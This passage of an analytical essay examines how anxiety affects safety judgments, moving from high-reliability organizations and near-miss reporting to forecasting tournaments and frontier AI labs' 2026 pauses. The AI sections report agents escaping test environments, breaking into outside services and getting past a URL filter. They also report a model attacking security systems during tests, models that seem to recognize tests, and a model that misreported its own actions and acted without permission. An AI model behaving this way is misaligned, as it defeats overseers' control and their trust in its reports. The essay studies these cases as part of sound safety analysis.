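Flin and Fruhen (2015), in *Managing Safety*, argue that managers rarely have complete or unambiguous information about safety, and that "requisite anxiety" combined with problem-solving skill helps them make the best use of what they have. Flin expects moderate unease to work best, because managers with too little ignore warnings and explain away anything ambiguous, while those with too much act on impulse, change their minds repeatedly or think in circles.

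This proposal comes from Janis and Mann's theory of stress rather than from data about safety managers, and Tait found little support for that theory among manufacturing executives. It is also hard to test. Flin says the best level of unease differs from person to person, so if a manager does badly, one could always say they had the wrong amount.

Flin suggests that an extremely anxious manager may be unsuited to the job or lack knowledge and support, but that the anxiety may also be a strong sign that the risks are out of control and work should stop. In the second case, calming the manager would remove a warning without reducing the risks.

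### One doubtful reading, three managers

In *How to Manage Risks with Chronic Unease*, Fruhen imagines an air traffic supervisor whose staff report a record number of arrivals in one hour. The supervisor could congratulate them or ask how much the record strained them and the system. People face a similar choice when an instrument reading seems doubtful.

Suppose a gas platform has two gauges on the same pipe. One shows dangerously high pressure and the other shows normal pressure. In the past, 95% of such mismatches came from a faulty gauge and 5% from a real blockage that would eventually burst the pipe.

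When a gauge gives an alarming reading, a complacent manager blames the gauge and orders a new one. The manager is usually right, which is dangerous because it reinforces the habit. A manager who dismisses ten such readings has a 60% chance of being right all ten times, and will by then believe that experience justifies dismissing them.

An uneasy manager assumes the high reading is real until someone shows otherwise. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recommends that pilots treat a tripped circuit breaker the same way. The uneasy manager asks whether the gauge has "failed" before and what else could explain both readings, then slows the flow and sends a technician with a portable gauge. A panicked manager instead shuts the platform down at once.

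We can measure every loss in hours of production. The technician's check loses 2 hours and finds nine out of ten real blockages, with no false alarms. A shutdown loses 100 hours and always prevents the burst. The uneasy manager orders a shutdown only if the technician finds a blockage.

| Manager | Average loss if a burst costs 1,000 hours | Average loss if a burst costs 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
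| Complacent | 50 | 2,500 |
| Uneasy | 11.5 | 256.5 |
| Panicked | 100 | 100 |

With the smaller accident, the uneasy manager does best and the panicked one does worst. If a burst would cause a loss of more than about 18,700 hours, the panicked manager does best, because even a one-in-ten chance of missing a blockage is too high. That manager would have made the right decision for a poor reason. Panic is also unreliable. A manager who orders a shutdown, cancels it and orders it again may leave the pipe at full pressure all evening, which is no safer than ignoring the gauge.

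The uneasy manager does better in the first case because an easy check can settle the matter. Without such a check, unease can only change the manager's decision threshold.

### Whether unease prevents accidents

Nobody seems to have compared managers' unease with their accident rates. There appears to be no established scale for unease yet, and Fruhen and Flin say only that their components provide a basis for measuring it.

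Serious accidents are also so rare that the comparison is difficult. Reason put the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation at about one per million departures. If uneasy managers halved this rate, researchers would need about 45 million departures under uneasy managers and as many under complacent ones to detect the difference reliably. An airline with 1,000 departures a day would take about 125 years to reach 45 million. Minor incidents are more common, but uneasy managers probably encourage people to report them, so a safer company could appear to have more.

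The case for unease therefore rests mostly on the high-reliability organizations, which researchers chose because they seemed successful. *What do we really know about HROs* points out that "nearly error free" was the researchers' own description. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley group, proposed that an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that almost any hazardous organization still in business would pass this test. They add that landing on aircraft carriers has a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

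Even if all the chosen organizations were very safe, studying only successes can't show why they succeeded, because organizations that had disasters might have been just as preoccupied with failure. Accident investigators have the reverse problem, since they study only failures. Flin cites a report on major corporate crises that found boards had asked fewer questions when things were going well, but boards that never had a crisis may do the same.

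Hospitals offer a rough test of these habits, because *High-Reliability Health Care* and similar work urged hospitals to copy them. According to *Safety III*, which argues for a rival approach, health care has made only limited progress in reducing preventable harm since 1999, outside a few areas. This is weak evidence against the habits, because many hospitals may never have properly adopted them.

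### Systems too complicated to foresee

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that some systems will have accidents no matter how careful their managers are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can foresee, even with requisite imagination, and problems spread faster than anyone can understand them.

Perrow also thought that efforts to make such systems safer often make them more complicated and so more dangerous. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A manager who responds to every worry by adding another safeguard could cause an accident in the same way.

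Dulac and colleagues accept the point about extra safeguards but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can also simplify a design, separate its parts or remove the hazard. They can limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, just as ship designers can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. Hopkins goes further in *Issues in safety science*, concluding that Perrow's theory fails to explain any real accident.

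Dulac and colleagues raise an objection to the high-reliability research that is more damaging to the case for unease. They argue that the organizations it studied were fairly simple. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers themselves reported that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components and flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a launch despite a possible problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why. A NASA manager would have had thousands of reasons for unease and could not have told from the feeling alone which of them mattered.

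### Turning unease into data

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but NASA (2021) notes that the company had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

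NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them, however minor. NASA receives the reports as an independent third party, removes details that identify people or companies, and looks for patterns. The FAA funds the system and agrees not to use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity through the system. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

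A single pilot's unease about a confusing instruction is easy to dismiss as nerves. If 40 pilots report the same instruction, the airport has a problem it can fix, even if no manager feels anxious. Reason thinks reports of near misses also keep people wary when accidents are too rare to do so.

People report their mistakes only if they trust the organization not to punish them unfairly. But Reason rejects a complete amnesty, and compares three mechanics who each miss a crack while inspecting an aircraft at night. The first uses a proper stand and bright lights. The second walks underneath with a flashlight to save effort. The third does the same because the stand is broken, no lights are available and the plane is about to leave. Reason blames the second mechanic but holds the company responsible for the third's mistake. His test is whether a colleague with similar training would probably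 have done the same in that situation. A lab could apply this test to a tester who missed a model's dangerous ability, and so reduce the fear of blame without excusing carelessness.

Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report. It is also hard to prove that the system saved lives. Reason wrote in 1998 that the rate of fatal accidents had been steady for 25 years, a period that includes the system's first two decades. But the figure may include countries without such a system, and the rate might have risen without it.

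### Aircraft carriers and AI labs

Writers on AI safety have often recommended that developers copy high-reliability organizations. The comparison is weakest where those organizations had their greatest advantages.

| Condition | Aircraft carriers and air traffic control | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Changes slowly, with only a few major changes in almost 75 years of carriers | New models several times a year |
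| Feedback | Each landing shows at once whether it went well | Quick for everyday misbehavior, none for a global catastrophe |
| Ways to fail | Mostly known | Often new with each model |
| Stopping work | Fairly easy in peacetime | Costs customers, and rivals may carry on |

Frontier labs have more in common with the Shuttle program, which launched under pressure with many technical questions unanswered and lost two crews. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organizations behind the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and warn that a company can follow all its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. That warning is useful to anyone reassured by a completed checklist, but the comparison includes only failures, so it can't show how often companies with the same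 weaknesses avoid disaster.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends high-reliability practices to AI developers but says they are "not a panacea", because AI poses new kinds of risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more hopeful, noting that some organizations stay safe despite unreliable equipment by actively managing its limitations. But those organizations knew what the limitations were, and a crew can work around a valve that sticks in cold weather more easily than around an ability that nobody knows a model has.

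Some of the labs' work does resemble work in the older industries. Staff who review alerts from monitoring software see many false alarms and learn fairly quickly whether each alert was real, like the manager with the two gauges. They could also become complacent in the same way. Someone can be terrified of superintelligence and still barely read the fortieth false alarm of the week, so widespread worry about AI doesn't guarantee unease about individual alerts.

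Near-miss reporting should carry over well to these everyday problems. Labs already have plenty of near misses, such as agents that get out of a test environment without doing much damage, and they have begun to publish some of them. They also have an advantage over airlines, because they can rerun a model hundreds of times from the moment before it misbehaved to find out why.

However, near misses help prevent a disaster only if the two have similar causes. The United crew's report would have been useful because the TWA pilots made the same mistake at the same place. A model that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape human control might produce no near misses. The lack of reports would then reassure people when they most needed to be uneasy, and the lab would have to look for the danger by other means.

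## What AI forecasts and lab decisions show

The evidence is limited to some forecasts old enough to check and a few occasions when a lab openly held a model back. People who thought AI was very dangerous predicted the near future about as well as people who did not. In the best-known delays, executives mostly cited a test result or an incident, and only once cited general alarm about what might happen. Fear may have had more influence on the decision to build frontier models in the first place.

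### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. About half were experts on these threats. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next few months or years.

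*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process designed to encourage accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. The two groups had four months and a good reason to change each other's minds.

The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Debate barely narrowed the gap.

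A difference in method could explain the gap without assuming that the experts are fearful or the superforecasters complacent. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and humanity has never gone extinct. AI experts think more about how the technology works and where it is heading. Two calm people who reason in these different ways could argue for months without agreeing.

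The tournament also measured participants' beliefs about risk but not how worried they were. Worry and risk estimates are only weakly related for other hazards, so some of the people who answered 3% may not have been worried.

### Whether concerned people forecast worse

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with what happened. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Participants had stopped forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

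| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four happened because language models improved very quickly, so they count as little more than one surprise. One surprise favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

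Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so both forecasts were too high, the experts' by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where it occurred.

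The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and how much long-run risk they saw. This counts equally against the view that people alarmed about AI are poor judges of evidence and the view that they foresee more than everyone else, since either should have made their forecasts differ in accuracy.

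The test is weak, though. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better overall than a rule that nothing would change. Questions that barely separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones make it hard to find a link between skill and beliefs about risk. Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it doesn't happen, but a larger set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

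Taking the median of everyone's forecasts in the tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A lab would probably get better risk estimates by pooling its reviewers' judgments than by choosing between the worried and the relaxed ones, provided the reviewers had not all picked up the same worry from each other.

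### Pairing concerned forecasters with sceptics

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute later ran a more intensive study, in which 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Again, neither side moved much toward the other.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected even a top crux to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly the world can change rather than about the events in the cruxes.

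When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the sceptics also took the danger from AI seriously, but they thought it was mostly far away, and someone who thinks so has little reason to delay a model this year. It would be interesting to ask the same 22 people again, since for much of 2026 AI agents were breaking out of the environments where developers had put them.

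The institute has since started a panel of several hundred experts who answer new questions about AI every month. Repeated forecasts could show whether people's estimates jump after alarming news and then drift back, as one would expect if a passing feeling had inflated them. Asking the experts each month how worried they feel would make the panel far more useful for this purpose, and would take a few seconds.

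### GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first famous case of a lab holding back a model. GPT-2 could write passable news stories, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for disinformation, spam or impersonation, so the company released only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

Of the decisions discussed here, this one comes closest to being based on general alarm. No incident had occurred, and no test had found what would now count as a dangerous ability. Staff had read the model's output and imagined what a malicious person might do with it.

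OpenAI and its partners used the delay to gather evidence. In one survey, 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. When OpenAI finally released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay no longer mattered much, because two Brown University graduates had built and published a copy in August.

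Critics treated the episode as a false alarm or a publicity stunt. The lack of misuse fits that view, but also the view that the delay gave people time to prepare. Machine-written text did become a nuisance on the internet a few years later, when models were much better. The worry was arguably about a real danger, but this model was too weak to cause it.

### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 had two causes. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services. Early tests also suggested that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the company as saying it "cannot rule out" this.

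OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the July incident. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

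"Cannot rule out" is a low threshold for a decision. OpenAI slowed down before it was sure that Astra was dangerous, and it used the time to find out. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluators suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

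The suspicion about hacking was therefore correct, and the pause resembles the uneasy manager who slows the flow and sends a technician to check the gauge. But one success is weak evidence of good judgment, because a lab that suspected every model would also have caught Astra. Judging whether OpenAI can tell which models warrant suspicion would require knowing how often it suspected a model of hacking and found nothing.

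The Hugging Face incident raised the standard Astra had to meet, even though Astra played no part in it. Applying a fear caused by one model to another can be a mistake, much as people who read a grim newspaper story can become more afraid of everything. Applying it to Astra was mostly sensible, because the models shared research systems with the same weaknesses.

OpenAI did check whether Astra would misbehave in the same way. It gave Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older model attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But on September 9 OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside signs that the model recognizes tests. A frightened reader would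 probably find the amendment more informative than Astra's result, with some justification.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay of Astra might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. The company always said it would release Astra eventually, and the pause changed when and how it did so. Worried developers can much more easily win an argument about when to release a model than about whether to release it at all.

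### The September 2026 pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web with no access to the real one. It found a gap in the filter that handles website addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, ending on October 1, according to the company's overview of its safeguards.

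OpenAI's pause was a very large response relative to the damage done by the agent, which had talked to a chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption was now false, and other runs relied on the same network restrictions. Because people at the company had written down the reasons for their confidence beforehand, they could see at once how much of it was no longer justified, whether or not they felt afraid.

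The second pause showed that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI had resumed its largest run in late August, believing the new requirements were good enough, but an agent got past them in about three weeks. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

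This could mean that OpenAI was not worried enough in August. The company could equally reply that nobody finds every gap in a large network on the first try, and that it found this one before anything serious happened.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A week later, with the second pause still in force, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned an October launch and that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

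Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By her account, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

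Beaumont calls this a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release to work on the safety of later, more capable models. Either way, the decision was prompted by test results that staff thought were worth raising concerns about. This is the closest thing in the public record to a safety decision that began with reviewers' concern, but nobody has said whether those reviewers were frightened or just saw two charts trending in the wrong direction.

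Comparing the new model with its predecessor made the decision easier, because people don't have to agree on how much deception is tolerable when a new model is plainly less honest than the old one. But this standard only stops a lab from getting worse. If the earlier model was already too deceptive, its successor could be slightly more honest and still be dangerous.

OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back, because it could keep selling the previous version and had better models on the way. The announcement came the day before AI executives, including OpenAI's president, were due at the White House to face questions about accountability, so the company had something to gain from being seen to act cautiously. These circumstances don't make the test results less real, but they are a reason not to assume that the company would be as strict with a model on which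 its whole year depended.

### What set off each decision

| Decision | Trigger | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | General alarm about misuse | Almost 9 months for the full model | Little misuse found, and others copied the model |
| Pause of August 2026 | An incident and early test results | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | More tests confirmed the hacking ability |
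| Pause of September 2026 | An incident | 11 days | OpenAI found that its August fixes had left a gap |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Test results that researchers raised | Not released | Work moved to later models |

All four rows are weak evidence that labs have stopped acting on alarm, because they rely mostly on OpenAI's own explanations. A company explaining a delay to customers and investors will mention its test results, not that its executives were scared. Labs do have far better tests than in 2019, and unfortunately far more incidents, so they could be relying less on alarm than they did then.

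Alarm could also have affected how OpenAI judged the test results. In September 2026, researchers were resigning in public and colleagues were endorsing their warnings. A drop in honesty scores that OpenAI might have dismissed two years earlier may have seemed intolerable that month. Outsiders can't check this because only the company has records of how it responded to similar results in calmer periods.

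The table also omits decisions to go ahead despite a concern, because companies don't announce the concerns they overrule. And when a lab does hold a model back, the harm this prevents can't be observed. GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, for example, so nobody can count how often it would have misled customers about deleted files. Researchers could partly make up for this by running a withheld model on a large sample of ordinary tasks in a sealed environment and recording what it does. That would give a rough idea of everyday harm, but not of the rare disaster that most worries people at the labs.

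### The argument for staying at the frontier

Although worry has so far appeared as a reason to stop, many of the people who fear AI most are building it. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* phrases the public's question to them as "Then why are you racing to build it?" Anthropic has long given the most explicit answer, describing its own existence as a kind of bet. Its argument is roughly as follows.

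1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI soon, whether or not this lab takes part.
2. A careful developer is less likely than a careless one to cause a catastrophe.
3. This lab is more careful than those who would take its place, and will remain so under pressure.
4. It can do the most useful safety research, and influence rivals and governments, only if it has models as strong as anyone's.
5. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel these benefits.
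6. Therefore the lab should stay at the frontier.

The argument is more or less valid, and few people dispute that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Most of the disagreement is about whether the lab will stay careful and how much it speeds up other developers.

A careful lab that joins the AI race can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how much the added competition makes labs hurry. In an invented example, suppose the rivals alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab joins, has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and would then run a 10% risk. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls to about 17%, so joining was right. But if the extra competition makes the rivals hurry and their risk rises above 25%, joining has increased the total risk. If the careful lab also hurries and its own risk rises to 15%, joining does net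 harm once the rivals' risk passes 22.5%. A little haste on all sides is enough here to make joining the wrong choice, and the lab has to estimate that haste itself.

Critics reply that this is how frightened people reason. Someone who feels threatened by a rival will see it as more reckless than it is and think of building faster as protection. This fits the theories, described earlier, that threatened organizations fall back on what they know and that some anxious people chase rewards more eagerly.

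The industry's history gives the critics some support. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that year. A group of OpenAI's staff later left, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and started Anthropic. Fear of less careful developers thus helped create both companies, and others now have the same fear about them. The founders may have been right about their rivals each time, but the number of companies in the race kept growing.

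An older case is the atomic bomb. Physicists who had fled the Nazis urged the United States to build one because they feared Germany would do so first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The fear that had started the project no longer applied, but almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working, many of them for other reasons by then, including the war with Japan.

The argument for staying at the frontier because rivals would carry on might be sound even if fear explains its appeal. It is more useful to ask whether its supporters would change their minds if the facts changed. People who sincerely want to stay at the frontier only for this reason should be eager for an agreement that slows their rivals too, and should slow down themselves when they would lose little by it. People driven by the threat will always find another rival to justify continuing.

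OpenAI's pauses are modest evidence that a lab can slow down even if others don't. The company stopped important work for about two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and it is still a frontier lab. These pauses don't show that a lab could stop for a year and remain at the frontier.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

In 2026 the leaders of both companies began calling for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing frontier AI development. Mills reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment research endorsed the essay's statement that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman also called for a slowdown, saying that companies lack adequate safeguards for their strongest systems.

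In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered a way to measure what the labs would be slowing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text they haven't seen. The usual score, log-perplexity, is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over N pieces of text

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that in fact came next. A model that is rarely surprised has a low score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Newer models score below 0.8, which is where Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics began to appear. Under the proposal, labs would commit not to pass agreed levels of capability until researchers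 had better ways to understand and monitor the models.

A numerical limit based on perplexity could reduce the influence of worry on safety decisions, because labs could debate the limit while calm and it would apply later however people felt. But perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how it behaves, so it would not have revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's deception or its acting without permission. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but preferred it to limits on computing power, because so much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

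The essay is also relevant to the claim that fear makes labs race. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern. Here alarm led a company to give up a small advantage, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. A cynic would say that a shared limit suits whichever lab is already closest to it. If OpenAI is sincere, though, it should be willing to accept a limit that its own next model would break.

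### Who is left to decide

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when the German threat faded, and historians usually describe him as the only one who left on grounds of conscience. He spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and won a Nobel Peace Prize for it, but after leaving he had no further say in what happened to the bomb.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people who care most about an organization's failings are often the first to leave, after which the organization no longer hears their complaints. Suppose nine reviewers at a lab put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 30%. The lab blocks any model whose middle estimate is above 4.8%, the limit worked out earlier for when releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The middle estimate is 6%, so the lab blocks the model.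 If the two most pessimistic reviewers resign, the middle estimate falls to 4% and the lab releases the model, even though nobody has changed their mind and there is no new evidence about it.

Whether this makes decisions worse depends on whether the two who left were right, and the forecasting tournament gives no reason to think pessimists are generally better or worse judges. Either way, the remaining reviewers will hear weaker arguments for blocking, because fewer people are inclined to make them.

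Resignation can also increase a person's influence. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and was in no position to stop a model. According to Axios, his warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, and members of Congress from both parties soon demanded action. Another year of internal memos seems unlikely to have achieved as much. Anthropic's head of alignment research, who publicly agreed with him but stayed, can still object to a particular model before anyone trains it.

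Some people take their influence to another lab. Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's long-term safety team in 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. If many people do the same, the lab they join becomes more cautious and the lab they leave becomes less so. The public may be no safer, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

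Companies can change who makes safety decisions without anyone resigning. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and a list of job titles wouldn't help much, because what matters is who can still block a release.

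Labs could check whether departures are shifting their decisions by having reviewers privately record their risk estimates before each release. They could later compare the estimates of reviewers who left with those of reviewers who stayed, and redo past decisions without the estimates from those who left.

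## Tested ways to reduce the bias and keep the warning

Psychologists have tested several techniques that might change how worry affects reviewers' judgments, so a lab may not have to choose between worried reviewers and calm ones. Some techniques help a person recognize or reduce their worry, while others change how a group collects estimates or argues about a plan. The evidence is better for the group techniques, but researchers have rarely tested either kind on experts who are afraid of what they are judging.

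### Working out where a feeling comes from

In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013), Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté made participants anxious about something unrelated to the decision in front of them. PsyBlog's *High Emotional Intelligence Dramatically Improves Decision-Making* describes one version, in which people had to prepare an impromptu speech and then decide whether to sign up for a flu clinic. Anxiety reduced risk taking more among people who were less skilled at identifying what causes their emotions. When Yip and Côté told participants what was making them anxious, the gap between the more and less skilled disappeared.

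A lab could copy this in about a minute by having a colleague ask reviewers, before they give an estimate, what is making them anxious and whether it has anything to do with the model under review. A reviewer who has spent the morning reading about another company's accident might then discount some of their unease.

A reminder may not be enough for developers who have been anxious for years. The habitually anxious people in Gasper and Clore's experiments discounted their anxiety only if they also thought the judgment should rest on facts, so the colleague should ask for the facts too. It is also unclear whether training in the skill would help, a question that Sambol, Suleyman and Ball leave to future research. In *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making*, they found that people who understood emotions better performed better on one emotionally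 charged task, but emotional intelligence made no clear difference in the balloon game.

### Reappraisal

Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently so that it becomes less upsetting, for instance by treating an alarming transcript as a puzzle. In 2010 Renata Heilman and colleagues induced fear and disgust in the laboratory and found that people who reappraised these feelings took more risks in the balloon game. In the Iowa Gambling Task, where players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid, they also did better at the stage when players begin to suspect which decks are bad.

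The card game result is more encouraging than the balloon result. Most people stop pumping the balloon too early, so taking more risk usually earns them more. But reviewers who took more chances with every model would only have raised their decision threshold. Learning sooner which decks lose money looks more like better discrimination. This benefit may not hold for everybody, since reappraisal improved women's choices and worsened men's in a later experiment with the card game.

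### Treatment for worry

Cognitive behavioral therapy is the recommended first treatment for generalized anxiety disorder, in which people worry excessively about many things. Hirsch, Beale and colleagues (2019), in *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder From A Cognitive Process Perspective*, add that its results for worry still need to improve. A lab would want to know whether treatment improves judgment as well as mood, but few studies have measured both.

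In one form of the therapy, patients write down their worries and later check what happened. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman studied 29 patients who did this. According to Inverse, 91.4% of the worries did not come true. That result is compatible with good judgment, since a patient who gave each worry a 9% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated. At the imaginary lab where 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, someone who worried about every model would find 90% of the worries untrue, but would still have been right to test every model.

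Afshari, Jafarian Dehkordi and colleagues (2022), in *Study of the effects of cognitive behavioral therapy versus dialectical behavior therapy*, measured thinking more directly. They randomly assigned 72 patients to cognitive behavioral therapy or dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches people to manage emotions and tolerate distress. Scores on a planning puzzle rose from 18 to 24 in the first group and from 18 to 29 in the second. But anxiety fell more in the first group, so feeling calmer was probably not the main reason people planned better. The study had no untreated group, and patients may have improved partly because they had seen the puzzle before.

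Therapy may also change how much people trust their own judgment. *An observational treatment study of metacognition in anxious-depression* followed 649 people through four weeks of internet therapy. Those with worse symptoms were less confident in their answers on a perceptual task, and confidence rose during treatment. But changes in symptoms explained only 1 or 2% of the variation in how much confidence changed, and a rise in confidence doesn't show that people's answers became more accurate.

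Beliefs about risk can improve even when the anxiety remains. *Low-intensity mindfulness and cognitive–behavioral therapy for social anxiety* reports a trial with 50 Japanese students in which four sessions reduced one kind of exaggerated expectation about social situations but not the symptoms of social anxiety. Relaxing first doesn't seem to help people reconsider their fears either. In an experiment with 189 participants, summarized by Behaviorist Book Club, people who had relaxed came up with no more alternative predictions than people who had been worrying, and didn't judge those alternatives to be any more likely.

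None of these studies seems to have tested whether treatment made people's probability estimates more accurate. A developer who is suffering has good reason to seek treatment anyway, but a lab shouldn't count on it to improve risk estimates.

### Private estimates and a second round

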